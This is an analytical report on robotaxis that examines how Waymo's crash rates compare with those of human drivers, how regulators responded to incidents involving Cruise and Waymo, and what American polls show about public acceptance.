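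Drivers also have reason to doubt that the money will come. A later council can cut a fund in a single budget, while permission for robotaxis is hard to withdraw once thousands of people use them. The power to block a service is therefore valuable to a union even if it would accept a fair payment. In Washington, the training fund was not enough to get the bill through committee, where it failed amid questions about workforce development (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). An offer of cash, guaranteed by law and paid before the fleets grow, would better test whether drivers want compensation or prohibition.

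## Whether robotaxis crash less than human drivers

Most estimates of the harm from delay start from Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The evidence for a large reduction in injury crashes on city streets is strong, because researchers working for insurers reached a similar result by a different method. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because fatal crashes are rare even among bad drivers. Outsiders cannot calculate reliable crash rates for Tesla and Zoox because neither company publishes enough about its mileage.

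### Counting the same kinds of crash

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact. Waymo says the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph in 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions to the police, so police records omit most of them.

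This mismatch is large enough to reverse the result. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported collisions on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Police recorded 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Comparing these rates directly would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous.

Researchers can correct for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human crash rate. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for this. Researchers can also compare only crashes that people are more likely to report, such as those with an airbag deployment or a serious injury. These crashes are rarer, so the comparison needs data from more miles of driving.

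Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, to match the way a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. This raises the benchmark, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationwide, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles.

### Comparing the same streets

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These areas tend to be dense and to have more crashes per mile.

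The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do.

### What Waymo's researchers found

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA, sorted them into 11 types and compared their rates with those of human drivers, based on police records. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer crashes with an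 airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo's latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles up to June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Its percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected under the human benchmark, and three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected.

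Assuming the human rate is exact, those counts give a 95% interval of 79 to 85 percent for the reduction in injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not a mistake in the benchmark, which is the more likely source of a large error.

### A check by an insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, addressed the reporting problem without estimating unreported human crashes. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. All three work for IIHS, which paid for the study.

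Of Waymo's 372 driverless collisions, 64 were judged certainly or possibly worth reporting. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate (95% interval: 60 to 75 percent). For crashes known to have caused a non-fatal injury, the rate was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent), a reduction very close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Across all companies, the records noted some police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents the researchers left out. If the same share applies to Waymo, adding those incidents back would bring its total to about 113 crashes, still 44 percent below the human rate. Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if at least 139 of its 308 excluded collisions had been left out wrongly.

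The study's funding and analysis are independent, but it relies on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. A company that hid crashes could mislead IIHS as easily as anyone else. However, hiding an injury crash from NHTSA would be illegal and hard to keep up, because the injured person usually has a claim.

Some of the study's detailed results are based on very few crashes. Waymo hit one pedestrian in a reportable crash, so the interval runs from 97 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers to 69 percent more. For cyclists, the estimate was 19 percent more crashes than human drivers, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62 percent fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's later data are more informative about cyclists, with nine injury crashes compared with a predicted 65.

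### How much the benchmark matters

The two sets of results differ most in Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 3 percent above that of human drivers and Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS figure rests on only two Waymo crashes, so San Francisco is more informative. IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of that gap arises because IIHS counts all crashes and Waymo's figure covers only those with injuries, but most of it comes from differences in the human benchmark.

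IIHS based its human benchmark on the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. IIHS counted 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, about five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this gap, which leaves a factor of 3.6 for location and other differences in method.

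The table compares Waymo's latest injury rates with both benchmarks. The IIHS figures come from 2021 to 2024 and are not corrected for unreported crashes, so that comparison is biased against Waymo.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | IIHS's human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 47% |
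| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 | 63% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied | |

Critics therefore reasonably doubt the size of the benefit when the company chooses the benchmark. Waymo's weighting for dense streets is sound in principle, but it accounts for much of the 90 percent figure in San Francisco. Outsiders can check the weighting because the company publishes crash counts and mileage for small areas of each city. Even on the harsher benchmark, Waymo's cars had at most about half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

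### Who caused the crashes

All these rates count crashes regardless of who caused them. For instance, a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 counts as a Waymo crash even though a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit the Waymo while it was waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

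Counting the crashes a robotaxi is involved in avoids arguments over blame and includes crashes it provokes by stopping suddenly. The count leaves out crashes that a robotaxi causes without being touched, which Waymo excludes because police data on human drivers also omit them.

Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was or may have been the main cause of 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, but the uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero. In Waymo's own data, rear-end collisions fell by 48 percent, the smallest reduction of any type of injury crash, and made up almost half of its injury crashes. A robotaxi has little control over an inattentive driver behind it, though its own unexpected braking could also contribute to these crashes.

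Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because people file liability claims against the vehicle they blame. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published two studies of such claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 76 percent fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, they had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo staff helped write the studies, so they are more useful as a different kind of data than as an independent assessment.

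### Newer cars, empty cars and sober drivers

Waymo's cars are newer than average, so better brakes and driver assistance might account for some of their advantage. The second Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions barely changed, at 86 percent for property claims and 90 percent for injury claims.

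Robotaxis are also often empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. About 19 percent of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45 percent when the car had passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent. This is convincing because it shows that the cars avoid violent impacts as well as injuries to their own occupants.

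The average driver is also a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough limit, if drunk drivers caused 30 percent of injury crashes, the same as their share of deaths, while driving almost no miles, the injury crash rate for everyone else would be 30 percent below the average.

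The next table shows Waymo's 82 percent figure adjusted for each objection. The adjustment for empty cars assumes that they would have had injuries as often as occupied cars.

| Change to the comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's published figure | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Empty cars treated as occupied | 75% |
| Only recent models in the human benchmark | 78% |
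| No drunk drivers in the human benchmark | 74% |
| All four together | 35% |

The last row is deliberately extreme, since people do leave some injury crashes unreported. The objections could make the benefit much smaller than Waymo reports, but it would disappear only if several of them held in full and the location weighting were also seriously wrong.

### Changing software and harder roads

Waymo's crash figures combine all its driverless miles, although the company has changed its software and vehicles many times. About 100 million of the 271 million miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so the total mostly reflects recent versions. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80 percent since Waymo's first such study, at 7.1 million miles, even as the company expanded into new cities and larger areas. A stable average doesn't guarantee that the next update is safe, because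 a new fault could appear on the road long before it changed a figure based on hundreds of millions of miles.

Waymo's reduction in serious crashes relative to human drivers rose from 92 percent in December 2025 to 94 percent in March and 95 percent in June. This does not show that the software improved, because an unchanged total of three serious crashes would produce almost exactly those percentages as the number expected of human drivers grew with the mileage. The total may also rise later, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as unknown until it obtains one.

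Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The benchmark accounts for this in the five cities studied, because it compares Waymo with human drivers on similar streets, but it cannot be used to predict results elsewhere. None of the five cities has much snow. Waymo began carrying paying passengers on freeways only in November 2025, so it has driven too few miles there to report a separate freeway crash rate. The 82 percent figure may therefore not hold through a winter in Boston or Chicago.

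### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. This assumes that human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the national rate for 2025. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, an equally dangerous fleet has a probability of e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without a death. That probability falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so the fleet must drive about 3/*r* miles.

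More common outcomes need far fewer miles, as the table shows. The fatal-crash rate comes from the IIHS study, in which human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles.

| Outcome | Rate for human drivers | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury, Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment, Waymo's benchmark | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
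| Crash with a serious injury or death, Waymo's benchmark | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash, IIHS areas without freeways | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million |
| Death, national rate | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The IIHS study's rate is the better match for Waymo's crashes because it counts vehicles and leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

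Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its category for serious injury or worse includes them, so at most three of the crashes it had classified by June 2026 were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have had six. The chance of such a fleet having one or none is less than 2 percent. The chance of two or fewer is about 6 percent, and of three or fewer about 15 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. Six is also probably an overestimate, since a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and none of Waymo's 64 crashes did.

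Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. The fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but it does not establish the 80 percent reduction assumed in the estimates of lives saved by earlier deployment. Waymo also points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are based on crashes between human drivers, so they cannot reveal a new kind of mistake that only software would make.

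A single death would not prove the opposite either, because a fleet with a death rate 80 percent below the national one would still have a 45 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's analysis does not include this death, because it covers five other cities and ends in June. At more than 4 million miles a week, the company should double its mileage within about 16 months, and an explicit count of fatal crashes would then be far more useful.

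### Why Waymo's record does not transfer to Tesla and Zoox

Robotaxi companies use different software, vehicles and operating areas, and their safety records in San Francisco differed too. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile there than Waymo's, though the data covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo. In the later IIHS study, Cruise's car was or may have been the main cause of 22 percent of its driverless crashes worth reporting, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. A combined average for robotaxis would have obscured Cruise's problems because Waymo drove more miles.

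Teoh and colleagues found 53 Zoox collisions up to the end of 2024, ten of them worth reporting. None of the ten was classed as driverless in the data. They could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox because only Waymo published suitable mileage, and without the distance driven, it is unclear whether ten crashes is a good or bad record.

The study has no separate figures for Tesla, whose robotaxi service began after the period the data cover. Tesla's large record from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) cannot show how often its cars would crash without a driver, because the person at the wheel can prevent the software's mistakes from becoming crashes.

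Researchers can learn a little from crash reports without knowing how many miles each fleet drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. This can show that intersection crashes make up an unusually small share of a fleet's crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

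Tesla and Zoox would need far fewer miles than Waymo has driven to show whether they injure fewer people than human drivers do. In 5 million miles on streets like Waymo's, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and a company that matched Waymo's record would have three or four, a difference too large to be luck. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

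## Failures on the road and how regulators responded

Regulators have acted most strongly against robotaxis after particular incidents, regardless of the cars' average crash rate. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. It barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 after the company's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks, although they hit nobody there. Between those two actions, state and federal agencies mostly let Waymo keep operating while it fixed its software.

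### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. The California DMV gave both companies deployment permits on 30 September 2021 (California DMV, 2021). In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph, dragging her. She survived with severe injuries.

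Cruise staff met the Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the crash. The department said the video it saw ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

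On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise stopped running driverless cars in every other city, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 Cruise incurred penalties of $112,500 from the commission, $1.5 million from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report.

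Cruise never restarted paid driverless rides. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The company had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines of about $2.1 million mattered far less than the loss of permission to operate.

The suspension was proportionate, mainly because Cruise had left information out of its account. New software could correct a dangerous manoeuvre, but the department relied on Cruise to report what its cars did and could not sensibly license a company whose reports it did not trust. The suspension was indefinite rather than permanent, and General Motors itself decided to give up more than a year later.

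### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it. It passed in front of the bus, near the children, and then along the other side past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report of the incident. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that others had done the same.

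Waymo traced the fault to a software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were holding it up, and drove on. Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives this explanation and lists 12 related citations and no collisions. The company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

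Austin's school district recorded 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, including one while a student was still in the road. Government Technology reported the district's complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The district asked Waymo to stop its cars during the morning and afternoon hours when students get on and off buses. Waymo refused because it considered its correction sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

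An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent its remote staff a question about whether the bus's signals were on. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

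Those five drivers show that robotaxis did not introduce this offence, but they do not excuse Waymo, which had more options than a motorist has. It could have programmed its cars to wait whenever a large yellow vehicle had stopped with flashing lights, whatever the remote worker replied. It could also have parked its empty cars near schools while buses were loading, with almost no inconvenience to passengers. The pause the school district had asked for would have affected more passengers, but only for part of each school day.

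On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents with a recall query, which examines whether a company's fix worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

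NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after the correction shows that the problem continued, but the correction may still have made them less frequent. The faulty behaviour first appeared about eight weeks before the correction was complete, and even if the incidents ended in March, there were roughly twice as many school weeks afterwards. A correction that halved the rate would therefore still leave about half of the incidents in the later period. Without the total number of incidents and their dates, outsiders cannot work out how much the correction helped.

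NHTSA is separately investigating a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries.

### Why a recall may leave the cars on the road

Under American law, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must give formal notice of the safety defect and fix it free of charge. A recall does not by itself forbid anyone to drive the vehicle. Waymo owns all its cars and can send them new software, so it has no customers to notify and does not need to bring the cars to a garage.

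A recall may change little on the day it is filed. Waymo filed its school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, 23 days after the last of the 3,067 cars had received the correction, so nothing changed for its passengers that day.

A company can also file a recall before it has a remedy. Waymo issued one in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed new software, and the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. CNN's *Waymo is recalling thousands of robotaxis. Here’s why* (2026) mistakenly reported that the company was pulling the cars "off the roads".

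The number of cars in a recall is also easy to misread. Waymo listed all 3,871 cars as defective because they ran the same software, but it knew of only 13 entries into construction zones.

Recalls are still useful because they put the company's explanation on the public record and give NHTSA something to check later, as it is doing with the school buses. Their main weakness is that a company does not have to show NHTSA that a correction works before its cars return to the roads where they failed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can require that evidence first, as it did in November 2026.

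### San Francisco's power cut and the July gridlock

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff more questions about dark traffic lights than the staff could answer. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day. It later updated the software, but the state did not alter the company's permits.

Under California's April 2026 rules, a company that ignores an emergency order to clear an area risks having its permit restricted or suspended, as Sierra Daily News and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* report. These powers carry out a law that California passed in 2024, before the power cut. They might not have helped much that night, because a car waiting at a junction for a remote worker's answer may be unable to leave on command.

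In July 2026 Waymo's cars were again involved in a traffic jam that lasted for hours. Mayor Lurie asked the Public Utilities Commission for stricter rules on how many robotaxis could operate, and where and when (Mitchell, 2026, *SF Mayor Wants Stricter Rules for Waymo After Traffic Chaos*). Mitchell suggests that the cars' cautious driving slowed other traffic, but offers no count of the cars or finding from the city to support this. It is therefore hard to judge how much Waymo contributed to the jam, or whether a limit on its fleet would have prevented it.

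About a month later, on 14 August, the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego and Sacramento. The commission's existing rules gave staff little reason to consider a traffic jam, but the commission could have changed them. After two episodes in seven months, it would have been reasonable to require a tested emergency plan. The city had already requested one, and it would not have taken any cars off the road on an ordinary day.

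### Freeway construction zones and the November ban

Waymo's problem with roadworks began in April 2026, about five months after it opened freeways to paying passengers. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The company gave two possible causes in its June recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Either the software had not recognised the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

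| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars that entered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Waymo began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Waymo paused freeway rides until late July and filed a recall in June |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November |

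The pause in May covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo returned to freeways in late July after software updates and other changes, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A little over three months later, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101 south of San Francisco. The following day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it, and a video spread widely.

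On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The company could still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which were Phoenix, Miami and Austin according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

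To have the ban lifted, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. The department set no date for a decision. In late November, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported a further recall over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already reported 13 in the spring, so at least some of the 11 must be new. If all 11 are, there were many more entries after July than the three the department described. Faisal writes that in early December there was still no date for a return to freeways.

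Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The 16 entries in the table do fall on only four dates, but 15 of them happened on three of those dates, because several cars running the same software made the same kind of mistake within a day. Waymo could prevent some of these failures without better sensors by keeping every car away from a closure as soon as one car makes a mistake there, and away from planned closures before any car arrives.

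The company also stressed that the November entries caused no injuries or collisions, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if none of the 16 entries led to a collision, the risk per entry could be as high as one in six, at 95 percent confidence. The people at risk were on foot, next to cars that were driving "at speed", according to Waymo's notice.

Waymo's good crash record is weak evidence against the freeway ban, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The ban still allowed its cars on city streets, where that record is strongest. Passengers lost time on longer routes, and some presumably went back to driving themselves or taking ordinary taxis, which carries its own safety risks. A narrower order might have closed only freeways with planned roadworks, but it would have depended on a reliable list of closures and would not have covered the police incident. Since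 Waymo had already paused once, changed its software and failed again, the department had good reason to ask for proof before the cars returned.

The state's silence between 11 and 17 November is harder to defend. If the hazard was imminent, road crews and the authorities in Arizona, Texas and Florida had an interest in knowing about it at once.

### Effects on places still deciding

Waymo faces "growing scrutiny" from state and federal authorities for failing to follow basic traffic rules, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). There is much less evidence that these failures changed decisions about whether to allow robotaxis at all.

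California's decisions before and after the Cruise crash allow a rough comparison. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill requiring a human driver in heavy automated vehicles ten days before the crash, and vetoed a nearly identical one the following year. The Public Utilities Commission took 241 days to approve Waymo's first driverless fares in San Francisco, in August 2023, but 42 days to approve the company's expansion to Los Angeles in early 2024, while Cruise was suspended. These decisions suggest that California's officials treated the failure as Cruise's and not as a reason to stop the whole industry, though they do not show that the crash had no effect, because the applications were different.

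Elsewhere, most known obstacles came from other disputes. The state bills that labour groups opposed had stalled by early May 2026, before that month's freeway entries, the July gridlock and the November ban. The school-bus violations and the power cut were already public by then and may have made it easier for undecided legislators to refuse to back the bills. Faisal describes the freeway ban, the school-bus investigation and the tied vote in Washington as one run of setbacks for Waymo, but does not report that the ban or the investigation influenced the vote.

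The link is more direct in San Diego, because transport officials there renewed their call for local control after the freeway ban. But the city council had already asked for more control in September, the month Waymo began carrying passengers there.

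## What the public thinks, and whether riding changes it

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half oppose driverless taxis in their own city. People who have ridden in one are far more positive. But they differ from other Americans in age, income and education, so the surveys cannot show how much of their confidence comes from riding.

### Riding, permission and safety

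Polls on whether people would ride in a robotaxi, whether robotaxis should be allowed, and whether they are safe measure different things. For example, someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may still be willing to let other people use one.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Seventy-one percent said they would be uncomfortable, including 43 percent who chose "not at all comfortable" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In January 2025, the motorists' association AAA found that six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 percent would trust one (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

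*Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 citizens by the polling company YouGov, found that 31 percent supported allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 51 percent opposed it. Sixty-five percent thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7 percent thought the driverless car was safer. When Gallup asked in October 2025 which mix of cars would make the roads safest, 58 percent chose all or mostly human-operated cars and 19 percent chose all or mostly driverless ones, according to James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

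These beliefs about safety conflict with Waymo's crash record on city streets. But the pollsters asked about driverless cars in general, and outsiders cannot calculate reliable crash rates for Tesla or Zoox.

### How wording moves the answer

Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) gives one of the most favourable national results. In July 2025, 45 percent of 1,542 adults said they were likely to try "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo" if it was available. Six weeks later, YouGov asked 1,002 adults which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, and only 9 percent picked the driverless one. The gap probably reflects the difference between the questions more than a change in opinion, since someone can be curious enough to try a robotaxi once and still prefer a human driver.

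| Pollster and date | What people were asked | Favourable to driverless cars | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | Likely to try a service such as Waymo | 45% | 56% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Allow driverless taxis in own city or town | 31% | 51% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Comfortable riding in a driverless car | 23% | 71% |
| Gallup, October 2025 | Which cars would make roads safest | 19% | 58% |
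| YouGov, August 2025 | Driverless or human-driven taxi, all else equal | 9% | 78% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Driverless car or average driver safer to ride in | 7% | 65% |

Survey questions about jobs vary as much. In a Pew survey of 4,631 adults, analysed by researchers at the University of California San Diego, about 85 percent believed that driverless cars would lead to job losses (KPBS, 2026). In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 59 percent picked job loss from a list of disadvantages, but only 43 percent expected a negative effect on the job market as a whole. Only that last question required people to weigh lost jobs against new ones. Wording may not explain the whole difference, however, because the Pew data date from 2021.

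In March 2026, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research project run by the firm Slingshot Strategies, asked 2,081 people about robotaxis. The share unwilling to use one fell only from 53 to 42 percent when people were told to imagine that the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Some people presumably object for other reasons, such as concern about jobs or a preference for human company, while others may not have believed the premise.

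### Whether trust is growing

Over the longer term, national trust has been flat or falling. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought human-operated cars would make the roads safest rose from 47 percent in 2018 to 58 percent in 2025. JD Power and a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produce an index of consumer confidence in self-driving vehicles. It stood at 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent (JD Power, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

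Comfort with robotaxis declined between 2019 and 2025, according to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The analysis covers only licensed drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. As the technology became better known, this group probably came to include more people who were not especially enthusiastic about it, which would lower average comfort even if nobody changed their mind.

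Two poll series show recent gains in public acceptance. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that AAA's measure of fear fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. That fall could be due to chance, since Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the 2025 poll a margin of error of 4.4 points. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey, 24 percent supported driverless taxis in their own city. Support then rose by seven points in eight months while opposition fell by seven, a change that sampling error alone is unlikely to explain. However, what appears to be an older YouGov poll found 32 percent in support and 54 percent against, so support may only have recovered from a dip.

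Riding can explain little of that increase, because the share of people who had ridden rose by only about one point. None of these polls is recent enough to show the effect of California's November 2026 freeway ban on Waymo.

### Cities with and without robotaxis

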